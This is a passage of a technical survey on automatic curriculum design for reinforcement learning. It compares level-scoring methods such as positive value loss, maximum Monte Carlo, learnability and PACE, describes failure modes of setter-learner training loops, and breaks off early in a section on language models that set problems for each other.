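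Mitsides and colleagues trained eight learners for two billion steps each and tested them on 1,024 unseen Craftax worlds. Learners trained with DiCode had an average return of 48.55, compared with 41.59 for the best alternative, ordinary PPO training with no setter. They made iron armour in 47% of episodes, against at most 15% for the other methods. They also defeated a gnome warrior in 15% of episodes and a gnome archer in 11%, while learners trained with the other methods never defeated either.

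The other methods included robust replay and a method that selects levels by learnability. Neither beat PPO without a setter, but they could only choose among random layouts of the same game. They could not give the learner better equipment or weaken its enemies, so the comparison partly reflects DiCode's much larger range of levels.

The next table shows what happened when Mitsides and colleagues changed parts of DiCode. Each altered version had five runs.

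| Version | Average return |
|---|---|
| Full method, with a 235-billion-parameter model | 48.55 |
| Parent level chosen at random | 46.44 |
| 80-billion-parameter model | 45.88 |
| 30-billion-parameter model | 44.38 |
| Model sets only the goal | 42.82 |
| Model sees neither a parent level nor the learner's results | 41.12 |

Most of the benefit disappeared when the model could set only the goal, so easier starting conditions and rules seem essential. The benefit also disappeared when the model had no information about the learner's performance. Choosing parents at random reduced the average return only slightly, but success against gnome warriors fell to 0.6%.

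A language model may not be necessary if people can supply the same knowledge about the game. *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the language model with hand-written rules based on Craftax's recipes, floors and prerequisites. The program starts practice episodes in newly generated worlds, with equipment and progress the learner has already achieved. It makes some tasks easier or harder depending on how often the learner succeeds. As in DiCode, part of the practice happens in the unmodified game.

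Three runs of this system earned an average of 46.7, and three more averaged 46.1. PPO without a setter earned 41.9 in the same number of steps. These results are close to DiCode's with the 80-billion-parameter model, though below its best. The first three runs defeated a gnome warrior in 20% of episodes, more often than DiCode's learners did. The testing procedures differed slightly and there were few runs, so small differences between the two systems mean little. But the results suggest that much of DiCode's advantage comes from knowing what to practise and where to start, which a language model can work out without anyone writing rules for each task.

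Hand-written rules can also keep the learner from practising what it needs. In earlier experiments with a 14-billion-parameter language model, Zhu and colleagues added several rules, one of which allowed a task only after the learner had reached a 30% success rate on each prerequisite. In the first runs they examined, success at entering the gnomes' mines never rose above 20%, so the rule blocked 27 later tasks. None of three runs with these rules learned to fight gnomes reliably. All three runs did when the researchers made the fighting tasks depend on an easier prerequisite, as did all three runs with randomly shuffled prerequisites.

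The average return did not reveal this problem. It was 44.6 across three runs with the rules and 44.5 across three without them, but the learners defeated a gnome warrior in about 2% of episodes with the rules and 17% without them.

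## Scoring levels when the best possible return is unknown

Replay and editing methods keep the levels where the learner's regret seems highest. Measuring regret exactly requires knowing the best possible return on each level, which is usually unknown. These methods therefore calculate a score from the learner's own attempts, whereas PAIRED trains a second agent to estimate the best return. The score determines which levels the learner practises on, so a score that estimates regret poorly can waste most of the training.

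### Positive value loss and maximum Monte Carlo

The two common scores both depend on a value function, a network that PPO trains alongside the policy. At each step t it takes the learner's observation o_t and predicts the return from there to the end of the episode, V(o_t). The prediction error for one step is

δ_t = r_t + γV(o_{t+1}) − V(o_t),

which is positive when the step went better than predicted.

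Positive value loss adds up the errors from each step to the end of the episode, changes negative totals to zero, and averages the results:

PVL = average over t of max(Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^{k−t} δ_k, 0).

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much later errors count. Maximum Monte Carlo compares each prediction with R_max, the learner's highest return so far on that level:

MaxMC = average over t of [R_max − V(o_t)].

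In 2021, Jiang and colleagues estimated regret with two scores, positive value loss and maximum Monte Carlo. They described positive value loss as highly biased, because its targets depend on a policy that may be poor, and proposed maximum Monte Carlo to reduce the bias.

An example shows how much both scores depend on the predictions. Suppose a learner crosses a maze in three steps and earns 0.6 on arrival. It nearly always earns 0.6 in this maze, but it once earned 0.9, the best possible, so its regret is about 0.3. If γ and λ are both 1, the errors from any step onwards add up to 0.6 minus the prediction at that step.

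| Step | Good prediction | 0.6 − V | 0.9 − V | Bad prediction | 0.6 − V | 0.9 − V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.3, counted as 0 | 0 |
| Score | | PVL = 0 | MaxMC = 0.3 | | PVL = 0.2 | MaxMC = 0.4 |

When predictions of the learner's return are accurate, maximum Monte Carlo matches the regret. Positive value loss does not, because it measures whether the learner did better than predicted rather than whether it could have done better than it did. Inaccurate predictions raise both scores.

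The errors do more harm on a maze that the learner has mastered. If the learner always earns 0.9 but the predictions are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, both scores are 0.5, which is higher than any score in the table, although the regret is zero. On a solvable maze where the learner has never succeeded, R_max is 0, so neither score can be above zero if the predictions are not negative, even though the regret is as high as it can be.

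Maximum Monte Carlo also misestimates regret when rewards arrive before the episode ends, because R_max counts reward from the whole episode while V predicts only the reward still to come. On such tasks, Jiang and colleagues used only the prediction from the first step, which covers the whole episode.

### What the scores measured in practice

Rutherford and colleagues tested both scores in JaxNav, a simulator in which a wheeled robot drives to a goal across an 11-metre-square map. They took their best learner trained by replay with maximum Monte Carlo and collected 2,500 random levels, 250 in each of ten bands of solve rate. They then recorded the scores while the learner played these levels again.

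On a solvable pass/fail level, regret is 1 − p, where p is the learner's solve rate, so a good estimate of regret should fall as the solve rate rises. Maximum Monte Carlo instead rose slightly with the solve rate and did not correlate with learnability, p(1 − p). Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that mastered levels often scored as high as levels the learner solved half the time.

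The correlation study covers one learner in one simulator, but the levels that the methods stored support its finding. Averaged over training, learners already had a solve rate of 84% on the levels stored by replay with maximum Monte Carlo, and 97% on those stored by ACCEL, the editing method. At least half of the random levels were ones the learner almost always solved. When mastered levels are this common, they can fill a store even if only a small proportion of them get mistakenly high scores.

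Rutherford and colleagues suspect that poor value predictions are the cause. The robot senses distances up to 6 metres and knows the direction of its goal, but it can't see behind walls. Two levels may therefore look identical at the start, even though the learner always solves one and always fails the other. The best single prediction for both is 0.5. On the solved level, the return of 1 is above the prediction, so positive value loss and maximum Monte Carlo are both positive at the start. On the failed level, the return is below the prediction, so positive value loss is zero and maximum Monte Carlo is negative. Both scores therefore favour the level the learner has already mastered.

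Results from a driving simulator fit this explanation. In *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*, Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026) used replay to choose among recorded traffic scenarios. Positive value loss did relatively poorly with 1,000 scenarios and better with larger sets. The researchers attribute the improvement to more varied experience, which led to better value predictions.

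### Would true regret have worked?

To judge the idea of regret separately from its estimates, Rutherford and colleagues trained a learner only on solvable levels, where the score used to choose them, 1 − p, is close to the true regret. Unlike learners trained with the other methods, this one did as well as a learner trained with their own method, described below, both on hand-designed JaxNav levels and in tests on each learner's worst levels.

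The same score did badly when unsolvable levels were also allowed, because it gives those levels the maximum of 1 although their true regret is zero. Avoiding this error requires knowing which levels are solvable.

A simple correction is to score any level the learner never solves as zero. Rutherford and colleagues also tested this, and it worked about as well as learnability in JaxNav but poorly in XLand-MiniGrid, where the rules and goals also vary.

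### Sampling For Learnability

Their own method, Sampling For Learnability, doesn't use value predictions to choose levels. With its default settings, it works as follows:

1. The program generates 5,000 random levels. The learner plays each for 2,000 steps, starting again whenever an episode ends, without updating its policy.
2. The program calculates p(1 − p) for each level and keeps the 1,000 highest-scoring levels.
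3. The learner trains for 50 rounds on batches of 256 levels. Half of each batch comes from the kept levels, chosen with equal probability, and half consists of new random levels.
4. The program discards the kept levels and returns to step 1.

The best settings depend on the task. In JaxNav, Rutherford and colleagues kept only 100 levels and trained on no others.

The levels that this method selected had an average solve rate of 59% and an average learnability of 0.22, close to the maximum of 0.25. The method produced more robust learners than replay or random levels in all four test settings, and than ACCEL in the three where ACCEL could run. On hand-designed MiniGrid mazes, however, most methods did about equally well, and its advantage appeared only on the learners' worst levels. Replay and ACCEL also improved when they used learnability as the score, which suggests that their original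 scores had limited their performance.

The exact shape of the score matters less than excluding levels the learner always or never solves. When Rutherford and colleagues gave all other levels the same score, the learner did worse than with p(1 − p), where p is the solve rate, but still better than with the earlier replay and editing methods. A score that peaked at a solve rate of 99% did badly.

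The main drawback is the extra simulation. Scoring 5,000 levels takes 10 million steps, while the 50 rounds of JaxNav training that follow use about 6.6 million. But the simulator runs thousands of levels in parallel on a GPU, and scoring requires no policy updates. A full run therefore took 46 minutes, compared with 42 for random levels and 84 for robust replay. With a slow simulator, scoring could take up most of the run.

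The method also requires a deterministic task with a clear pass-or-fail outcome. Rutherford and colleagues suggest extending it to other tasks by using the variance of returns. Monette and colleagues developed this into a score for deterministic tasks with any range of returns. But the variance, like p(1 − p), can stay high on levels where the outcome depends on luck.

### Scoring missed opportunities

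In January 2026, Mead and colleagues proposed Maximised Negative Advantage, a score that still uses value predictions, but uses them to find evidence that the learner missed an opportunity. Positive value loss is high when an attempt goes better than predicted, but attempts at hard levels tend to go worse than predicted.

The argument starts with a deterministic environment, where repeating the same moves always leads to the same place. For example, a learner begins a maze with a predicted return of 0.3 and reaches a square where the prediction is 0.9. It then takes a wrong turn, the prediction falls to 0.2, and time runs out with no reward. If the predictions are correct and there is no discounting, the best policy can earn at least 0.9, because it could repeat the moves to that square and continue from there. The learner's expected return at the start was 0.3, so its regret is at least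 0.6. Positive value loss gives this attempt a score of zero.

In practice the score uses a related comparison. Let v_n be the reward collected in the n steps after step t, plus the discounted prediction for the place the learner has then reached. The gap

G_t^(n) = max(v_0, …, v_n) − v_n

measures how far the latest estimate has fallen below the highest so far. From the start of the failed attempt, the estimates are 0.3, 0.9, 0.2 and 0, so the gaps are 0, 0, 0.7 and 0.9. The program takes a weighted average of the gaps, with weights (1 − λ)λⁿ, and then averages over all starting steps t.

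This solves one problem with the older scores. On the mastered maze, the predictions were too low but rose steadily, from 0.3 to 0.5, before the return of 0.9. Every gap is zero, so the maze correctly scores zero. Predictions that are too high can still cause trouble, because an unsolvable level may look promising until time runs out. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero for any level the learner has never solved, which also excludes solvable levels it has not managed yet.

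### Building the level as the learner explores

Mead and colleagues combined this score with a new kind of setter, meant to avoid PAIRED's difficulty in learning which of its many choices mattered. Their method, Dynamic Environment Generation (DEGen), builds only what the learner is about to see:

1. The program places the learner at a random position in a level with no contents yet.
2. The setter fills every undecided square in the learner's 5 × 5 view with a wall, an empty space, the goal or, in some experiments, a key or a locked door.
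3. The learner takes one step. If new squares come into view, the setter fills them before the learner moves again.
4. After the episode, the program divides the score among the learner's steps. Each of the setter's choices earns the part from the steps between that choice and the next.

The setter therefore gets feedback throughout the episode and makes no choices about squares the learner never sees. The learner's unpredictability also makes the levels more varied.

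The hardest tests used mazes with a key and a locked door. In most random mazes of this kind, the learner can reach the goal without the key, so it rarely has to learn to use one, but every test maze required the key. The table shows average solve rates on eight hand-designed mazes over eight runs. The last two columns are for learners that trained on larger grids and were then tested on the same mazes.

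| Method and score | No key, 13 × 13 | Key, 13 × 13 | Key, 17 × 17 | Key, 21 × 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 76% | 52% | – | – |
| Sampling For Learnability | 88% | 68% | – | – |
| Replay, positive value loss | 75% | 3% | – | – |
| Replay, maximum Monte Carlo | 83% | 29% | – | – |
| Replay, new score | 92% | 84% | 77% | 43% |
| ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 86% | 72% | – | – |
| ACCEL, new score | 91% | 90% | 57% | 31% |
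| Setter builds whole level first, new score | 34% | 8% | – | – |
| DEGen, new score | 96% | 93% | 78% | 80% |

The new score raised replay's solve rate on the key mazes from 29% or less to 84%. Generating levels step by step also worked much better than building the whole level first, but DEGen clearly beat replay with the same score only on the largest grid. DEGen also depends on the new score. When Mead and colleagues trained its setter with either of the older scores, the learner did no better than one trained on random levels.

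PAIRED did very badly on the key mazes, probably because its reference agent hadn't learned to use the key either.

DEGen did better but took much longer, at about 26 hours per run compared with 7 for replay and 6 for ACCEL. Mead and colleagues compared the methods after equal numbers of learner updates, so the table doesn't show what replay could achieve in the same time. DEGen also requires working out which parts of the level the learner can see, which is simple on a grid but harder in a three-dimensional game or a robot simulator.

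The new score did not always give the best results. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes to marked squares, ACCEL solved 51% of test attempts with maximum Monte Carlo and 21% with the new score. DEGen solved 49% and Sampling For Learnability 2%. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, and many of the rest are probably hard. Mead and colleagues suggest that a score biased towards easier levels may help in this setting.

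### Scoring a level by how much the learner changes

Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, published in May 2026, measure how much practice on a level would change the policy network's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Let θ be these parameters, J the learner's expected return on the level and α the size of a training step. A small change Δθ alters the return by approximately ∇J · Δθ, where ∇J is the gradient, the direction in which J rises fastest. If training follows the gradient exactly, Δθ = α∇J, so

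improvement ≈ ∇J · Δθ = ‖Δθ‖²/α.

For example, if α is 0.1 and two parameters change by 0.03 and 0.04, the score is (0.0009 + 0.0016)/0.1 = 0.025, which is the predicted rise in return. In theory, a level the learner has mastered and one far too hard for it both score zero, because small changes to the policy don't improve the return on either.

PACE selects levels by replay. After the learner plays a level, the program makes a temporary update to the learner's parameters, measures the change and discards the update. This requires some computation, but no further play or estimate of the best possible return.

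Yuan and colleagues present the derivation as motivation rather than an exact account of training. PPO only estimates the true gradient, using a few attempts. Noise in that estimate also changes the parameters, and because the change is squared, the noise does not average out to zero. A level that depends on luck could therefore score highly even if the learner has nothing to gain from it. The formula also predicts improvement only on the level being scored.

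Over ten runs, PACE's learner succeeded in an average of 83% of attempts on 12 human-designed mazes, compared with 70% for ordinary replay, 65% for both robust replay and ACCEL, and 60% for random levels. On 51 × 51 mazes, much larger than its 15 × 15 training levels, it succeeded 72% of the time. In the survival game Craftax, its average reward was 31.2, compared with 27.7 for random levels and 25.4 for ordinary replay.

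These figures probably overstate how well PACE performs, because Yuan and colleagues used the same 12 mazes and 20 Craftax worlds to choose settings. In Craftax, PACE also trained on new random levels, while robust replay and ACCEL did not, so its way of scoring levels may not explain all of its lead over those two. The paper gives two values for PACE's main summary statistic in Craftax, 0.694 and 0.750, but PACE ranks first with either. The paper does not compare PACE with Sampling For Learnability, so it doesn't show which is better.

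### Which score to use

No single score has performed best in every setting, even within one simulator. In the driving experiments of Koprulu and colleagues, maximum Monte Carlo was the most reliable of the regret estimates. With 10,000 scenarios, it reached a 99% success rate using over 55% fewer interactions than random selection. With 80,000 scenarios, learnability did best, using 72% fewer interactions than random selection.

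Learnability is a sensible first choice for pass/fail tasks with a fast simulator. It also takes little compute when many vehicles share one policy, because a single episode gives a solve rate across all of them. This estimate is rough when a scenario contains only a few vehicles.

Maximised Negative Advantage is the better option when few random levels require an important skill, as with the locked doors. It adds little overhead to replay or ACCEL. DEGen's extra overhead is worthwhile mainly when levels are too large for random search to find useful ones.

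Maximum Monte Carlo still makes sense when most random levels are impossible or very hard, especially with a method like ACCEL that can build up from easy levels. The case for positive value loss is weaker, although *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) still uses it to decide where the learner needs more practice. For tasks with graded returns and little luck, PACE is worth testing against a baseline of random levels.

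On pass/fail tasks, researchers can check any scoring method by measuring the learner's solve rate on a sample of the stored levels. If most solve rates are close to 100%, the learner is spending its time on levels it has already mastered.

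## How the loop fails in simulated environments

The setter and the learner each train on data that the other produces, so training can go wrong even when the setter has a sensible reward and scores levels accurately. Impossible levels can stall a run, and so can regret that no policy can remove. The failures below can happen even when every level is solvable and the learner can still improve with practice.

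### When the setter stops exploring

A maze with 25 blocks takes PAIRED's setter 27 choices among 169 squares, but the setter gets a single reward for the whole maze. If three of the blocks formed the wall that made the learner fail, training makes all 27 choices more likely, including the 24 that did nothing. The same maze can also earn a different reward a little later, because the learner and the reference agent are both changing.

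*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the setter's entropy often collapses under these conditions. The entropy of one choice among 169 squares is ln 169, or about 5.1, when every square is equally likely, and 0 when the setter always picks the same one. A setter that finds a high-reward design early may repeat it until it rarely tries anything else. When this happens, the logged entropy falls sharply and the levels lose structure. When the setter could use up to 60 blocks, its mazes became emptier as training went on.

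The standard settings for PAIRED gave no reward for entropy. Mediratta and colleagues added an entropy bonus for the setter, weighted between 0.01 and 0.1 depending on the environment, and smaller bonuses for the learner and the reference agent.

### When the learner falls behind

PAIRED failed differently in car racing. The learner's return on the setter's tracks stayed below the reference agent's throughout training. After about two million steps the tracks became much simpler, but the reference agent still did better on them, so the setter kept earning a reward. After five million steps, the learner could not drive simple round tracks that the reference agent found easy, although both used the same algorithm and trained on the same tracks.

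The regret was real here, since the learner could have done better, but the tracks were not teaching it how. Mediratta and colleagues therefore had the learner copy the reference agent. At regular intervals, they added this term to the learner's loss:

D(ρ‖π) = Σ_a ρ(a | s) ln [ρ(a | s) / π(a | s)],

where ρ is the reference agent's policy and π is the learner's. The term is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. In OpenAI's robot-arm game, the learner copied the setter only after failing a goal, but here the copying happens regardless of the result. In a two-way version, the reference agent also copies the learner.

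The table shows average solve rates on 12 test mazes over five runs, and average returns on 20 Formula One tracks over ten.

| Training method | Mazes, 25 blocks | Mazes, 0–60 blocks | Formula One |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 24% | 21% | 26 |
| Entropy bonus | 45% | 52% | 498 |
| One-way imitation | 18% | 49% | 129 |
| Two-way imitation | 18% | 11% | 220 |
| Entropy bonus and one-way imitation | 59% | 47% | 386 |
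| Entropy bonus and two-way imitation | 39% | 45% | 641 |
| Robust replay | 64% | – | 531 |
| ACCEL | – | 61% | – |

The entropy bonus helped in all three settings. Imitation was less reliable, and by itself it sometimes did no better than plain PAIRED. One possible reason is that copying makes the two agents more alike, which shrinks the difference the setter is trying to find. In the 25-block mazes, the agents already earned similar returns, so the learner had less need to catch up.

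A different repair worked best in each column, so a trained setter needs tuning for each new environment. Mediratta and colleagues chose their settings using three of the test mazes and three of the test tracks, which makes the repaired versions look somewhat better than they would on new levels. ACCEL's 61% is far below the 90% its developers reported, probably partly because the developers ran test episodes in parallel. This overcounts short episodes, and successful episodes tend to be short.

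Better exploration does not fix every failure. When Mediratta and colleagues replaced the trained setter with random edits but kept PAIRED's way of estimating regret, the learner did worse in mazes than with the entropy bonus. On the two-legged walker, the random-edit version beat PAIRED but not ACCEL, which makes similar edits but uses a different score. Mead and colleagues still found that setters that build the whole maze first produce levels with too little variety.

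### Goals that exploit one learner's quirks

PAIRED rewards its setter with the difference between two agents' returns, which may come from an accident of training rather than from the difficulty of the goal. Suppose two simulated arms, Alice and Bob, learn to throw a ball at a target on the left or on the right. Alice scores 0.8 on the left and 0.3 on the right, while Bob scores 0.2 and 0.7. If Bob is the learner and Alice the reference agent, the setter gets a reward of 0.6 for the left target and −0.4 for the right, so it proposes only the left. That is useful if Bob soon catches up, but if Bob doesn't, the setter can keep proposing the left indefinitely while neither arm practices on the right.

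Du and colleagues warn that this arrangement can do harm when the two agents' abilities diverge too quickly. Their four-player method, Curriculum Self Play (CuSP), adds a second setter that earns Bob's return minus Alice's. In the example, it would earn 0.4 for the right target. Each round works as follows:

1. Each setter proposes a goal.
2. Alice attempts the goal from the setter that favours Alice, and Bob attempts the goal from the setter that favours Bob. Both update their policies.
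3. Alice and Bob swap goals, attempt them and update again.
4. Both setters update, using the results for both goals.

Each learner therefore practises goals that it is relatively good at as well as goals that expose its weaknesses.

Adding a second setter does not by itself prevent narrow goals. In a ball-tossing task, a single setter with PAIRED's reward had settled on the corners of the goal space after 2,000 rounds. Early in training, both learners fail nearly everything, so regret is close to zero almost everywhere and the setter gets little information about which goals to set. Du and colleagues imitated this with an artificial reward that was flat apart from one small peak. PPO never found the peak, but soft actor-critic, which rewards entropy and reuses stored experience, did, so CuSP uses it to train its setters.

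When Du and colleagues tried asymmetric self-play with a setter that earned a reward only if the learner failed, the setter also proposed a narrow range of goals, clustered in one corner of the goal space. The learner mastered that corner but did badly elsewhere. Rewarding the setter at every step, according to the learner's distance from the goal, produced more varied goals.

Clustering is only weak evidence that a setter is exploiting a quirk, because CuSP's setters also chose goals near the corners before training. Clustering is more worrying when the goals stay in one place and the setter's reward stays high. One test is to have a second learner with a different random start attempt the same goals. If it learns them easily, the goals are probably hard only for the first learner.

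Du and colleagues tested CuSP on goals outside the training range, with three runs per method. It generally matched or beat random goals, Goal GAN and self-play with imitation. The difference was clearest on a two-legged walker trained on targets up to 10 units away. With CuSP, the walker learned to reach much more distant targets, where the other methods failed, though it used its torso to move. Removing parts of the system showed that the second setter helped on most tasks, but the entropy bonus and the updated store of past goals mattered more. The walker, however, seemed to do better without the entropy bonus.

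### Forgotten skills and out-of-date scores

A learner that moves on to harder goals may lose the ability to reach earlier ones. A replay setter can easily miss this because it rarely returns to levels with low scores. The average return during training may not show the loss either, because it covers only the levels the setter now chooses. The clearest sign is a falling solve rate on a fixed sample of old levels whose stored scores have not changed.

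The staleness term in *Prioritized Level Replay* eventually brings such levels back. If a share ρ of replays depends on staleness and the store holds N levels, a level with a negligible score returns about once every N/ρ replays. With 4,000 levels and ρ = 0.3, that is a wait of about 13,000 replays. With a larger ρ, forgetting shows up sooner, but the learner practices more on levels it still remembers. *Avalon-M1* (2026) uses the same rule with ρ = 0.05, so the wait is six times as long for a store of the same size.

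CuSP updates its records without replaying anything. Alice and Bob each have a value network that predicts their return on any goal, and the difference between the two predictions gives a fresh estimate of regret. The system then sets

regret = β × old regret + (1 − β) × new estimate.

With β = 0.1, an old regret of 0.5 and a new estimate of 0.1 give a stored value of 0.14. The updates begin only after a delay because value networks are unreliable early in training. In a test with an artificial reward whose peak moved slowly, a setter with these updates found the peak, while one without them lagged behind it.

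The second setter also helps when Alice, the reference agent, loses a skill that Bob still has. Alice's return on goals that need that skill falls relative to Bob's, so a PAIRED setter becomes less likely to propose them, while the second setter, which favours Bob, becomes more likely to.

### When the setter changes the odds

Some features of a level stay hidden until after the learner has to act. A setter that controls these features also controls how often each one occurs, and the learner adapts to those frequencies.

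Suppose a delivery robot can cross a bridge or take a detour. Once deployed, it will find the bridge open 80% of the time, but it can't tell in advance. Crossing earns 1 if the bridge is open and 0 if it is closed, and the detour always earns 0.6. The robot should try the bridge, which earns 0.8 on average. But the setter closes the bridge in half of the training levels because closed bridges cause more failures. Crossing then averages 0.5 in training, so the robot learns to take the detour. After deployment, it earns 0.6 per trip instead of 0.8. More training won't help, because the detour is the better choice on the training levels.

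The robot will also misread clues. Suppose a warning light is on at 60% of closed bridges and 30% of open ones. In use, a bridge with its light on is open with probability

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 2/3,

so the robot should still cross. In the training levels, the probability is

0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 1/3,

so it learns to turn back.

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, propose two corrections. The simpler one draws the hidden facts at their real frequencies and lets the setter control everything else. They tested it in a game where the learner passes through up to eight rooms and then eats an apple or a banana. The apple is the right choice in 70% of levels but gives a reward of only 3, while the banana gives 10 when it is right. Always choosing the banana gives an average reward of 3.0,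 against 2.1 for the apple. Ordinary robust replay kept switching which fruit was right, and its learner did worst of all. When the right fruit was drawn at its real frequency, replay could still add rooms gradually, and the learner came to choose the banana.

This correction has a cost when the hidden facts affect the whole episode, because the setter can no longer give extra practice in rare conditions. The other method, Sample-Matched PLR (SAMPLR), leaves the setter in control and changes the outcomes that the learner trains on:

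1. The learner plays the setter's level, for example one with a closed bridge and the light on.
2. At each step, the program redraws the hidden facts, using their real probabilities given everything the learner has seen. In the example, it opens the bridge two times out of three.
3. A second simulator applies the learner's action to the redrawn level and returns a reward and a next state.
4. The learner trains on that outcome, while the original level continues unchanged.

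The setter can therefore show the robot many warning lights, and the robot still learns what a warning light means in practice. Changing how often a situation comes up in training does not change the best action in it, because the policy can respond to each situation separately. Jiang and colleagues prove that if the learner's return is within ε of optimal on the levels with the highest regret, it is within ε of optimal on every level. The optimal policy here is the one that is best under the real odds.

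The SAMPLR experiments used racetracks with patches of invisible ice where the car can't brake or accelerate. In training, ice was meant to cover about 6% of the track on average. The table shows average returns on Formula One tracks over ten runs.

| Ice on the test tracks | Random levels | Robust replay | Replay, ice at its real frequency | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real frequency | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
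| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |

SAMPLR did better on very icy tracks without making the car too cautious on ordinary ones. Uncorrected replay used less ice than random levels did. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because ice-free tracks allow higher returns and therefore higher regret. A setter can evidently make a condition either too rare or too common, so designers have to measure how much it changes the odds.

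SAMPLR requires the real frequencies and a simulator that the program can reset to any state. It is unnecessary for anything the learner can see, such as the goal given to a goal-conditioned policy. It is most useful when designers know the real frequencies and care about average performance, because minimax regret, by design, does not depend on how common each level is.

A setter can also break the connection between a clue and its hidden cause. *Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning* (2025) gives the example of Sokoban with coloured boxes. When setters could choose the colour, they created misleading tasks and the learners failed to converge. The remedy was to exclude those tasks.

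### When the learner stops being able to learn

Even with well-chosen levels, the learner's network can deteriorate during a long run. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* examines this in Kinetix, a simulator that generates two-dimensional physics puzzles from shapes, joints and thrusters. Small puzzles have up to 7 shapes and 1 joint, and large ones up to 16 shapes and 6 joints. In most experiments, PPO learners trained for two billion steps, with five runs each, and were tested on random and human-designed puzzles they had not seen.

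Learners trained with replay showed several warning signs, most of them strongest on the large puzzles:

- The network's weights kept growing, so each update changed them by a smaller proportion.
- The value network became worse at ranking situations by the return that followed.
- The network's internal representations of different situations became more alike.

With replay, the learner earned higher returns than with random levels, but it also had larger gradients, more similar representations and poorer value rankings. A learner can therefore be deteriorating even when its returns are good. The comparison does not show that replay caused the deterioration.

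On large puzzles, positive value loss stayed high for levels with low solve rates and low learnability. The paper interprets this as replay continuing to favour levels that no longer helped the learner. Irreducible regret would produce a similar pattern, as would a decline in the learner's ability to learn. However, the paper's settings list maximum Monte Carlo as the score for choosing levels, so levels with high positive value loss may not have had high priority.

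The researchers then tried several known repairs without changing how replay chose levels, and settled on two for the value network. The first, weight clipping, limits the size of every weight after each update. The second divides the possible returns into 51 bins and trains the network to predict a probability for each, which limits the push on each output however large the error is. Ordinary training penalises the square of the error, so an error of 50 pushes on the prediction 50 times as hard as an error of 1.

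Together, the repairs raised solve rates and returns on small, medium and large puzzles, though on the large ones clipping alone did about as well as both repairs. The repairs also worked for ACCEL and Sampling For Learnability. But they helped learners trained on random levels too, where no setter was shifting the tasks, so at least part of the problem comes from long PPO training in general.

Longer training made the difference clearer. On small puzzles, the ordinary learner's return declined between two and five billion steps, while the repaired learner's kept rising. The ordinary learner did better with more puzzles running in parallel, up to 2,048, but gained little more at 4,096. The repairs helped with both 2,048 and 128 parallel puzzles, so they may suit teams that can't run so many simulations.

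In another test, learners trained on small puzzles, then medium ones, then small ones again. When the ordinary learner returned to small puzzles, it lost much of its gains on medium ones, even though it kept its store of levels throughout. The repaired learner retained more. Replay alone may therefore not be enough to prevent forgetting. All of this evidence comes from training with PPO in Kinetix, and the experiments do not show which warning sign, if any, causes the decline.

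### Diagnosing a failing run

Several of these failures look the same on a plot of average return. The checks below help tell them apart, and most need only a few extra test episodes. Some of the checks also apply to language models that set problems for each other, which can collapse too.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The setter's entropy drops and its levels become empty or alike | The setter has stopped exploring | Raise the entropy bonus and compare with random levels built under the same limits |
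| The reference agent always beats the learner while levels get simpler | The learner has fallen behind | Test the learner on the simplest levels, then try imitation |
| Goals stay in one region and the setter's reward stays high | The setter is exploiting one learner's quirk | Train a second learner, with a different random start, on the same goals |
| The setter's reward falls to almost nothing | The learner has mastered the levels, or the setter can't find hard ones | Test the learner on held-out levels |
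| Levels keep a high score but the learner never improves on them | Impossible levels, irreducible regret or a poor score | Look for a solution with a search program or a stronger agent, and check what the learner can see |
| The learner fails old levels that still have low scores | Forgetting and out-of-date scores | Replay a fixed sample of old levels without training on them |
| The learner is too cautious or too bold in use | The setter has changed the odds of hidden events | Compare how often each event happens in training and in use |
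| Return stalls while weights grow and value rankings get worse | The learner's network is deteriorating | Train a new learner on the same stored levels, or repeat the run with weight clipping |

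## Language models that set problems for each other

In a maze, the program can always check whether the learner has reached the green square. But when a language model writes problems as text or code, a problem may have no definite answer or may come with a wrong one. The quality of the grading therefore matters as much as the difficulty of the problems.

### One round of the loop

In Absolute Zero, the system of Zhao and colleagues, one model plays both roles and Python checks the answers. Each task consists of a program, an input and an output, one of which the learner has to work out from the others. When the missing part is the output, a round works as follows:

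1. The setter reads a few of its past tasks, along with an instruction to write something different, and writes a program and an input.
2. Python runs the program. If it fails, the system discards the task. Otherwise, the result becomes the correct answer.
3. The learner reads the program and the input, and predicts the output several times.
4. Python compares each prediction with the correct answer. The learner earns 1 for a correct prediction and loses 0.5 for a wrong one, or 1 if the answer is in the wrong format.
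5. The setter's reward depends on the share of correct predictions. The rewards from both roles then update the model's weights.

For example, the setter might write a program that reverses a list and then removes every second item, and choose the input [3, 1, 4, 1]. The learner has to predict the output, [1, 1].

In *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), two copies of a model take turns training, one as the setter and the other as the learner. The setter writes a maths question, the learner answers it several times, and the system treats the most common answer as correct. The learner gets a reward of 1 for each answer that matches it. The system has no interpreter, or anything else outside the models, to check whether the most common answer is right.

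### What the setters earn

Let p be the share of the learner's attempts that are correct. Absolute Zero pays its setter 1 − p, but pays nothing if p is 0 or 1. R-Zero can't measure p, so it uses s, the share of attempts that give the most common answer. It pays min(s, 1 − s), minus a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch. With eight attempts, the rewards before this penalty are:

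| Value of p or s | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/8 | 7/8 | 1/8 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

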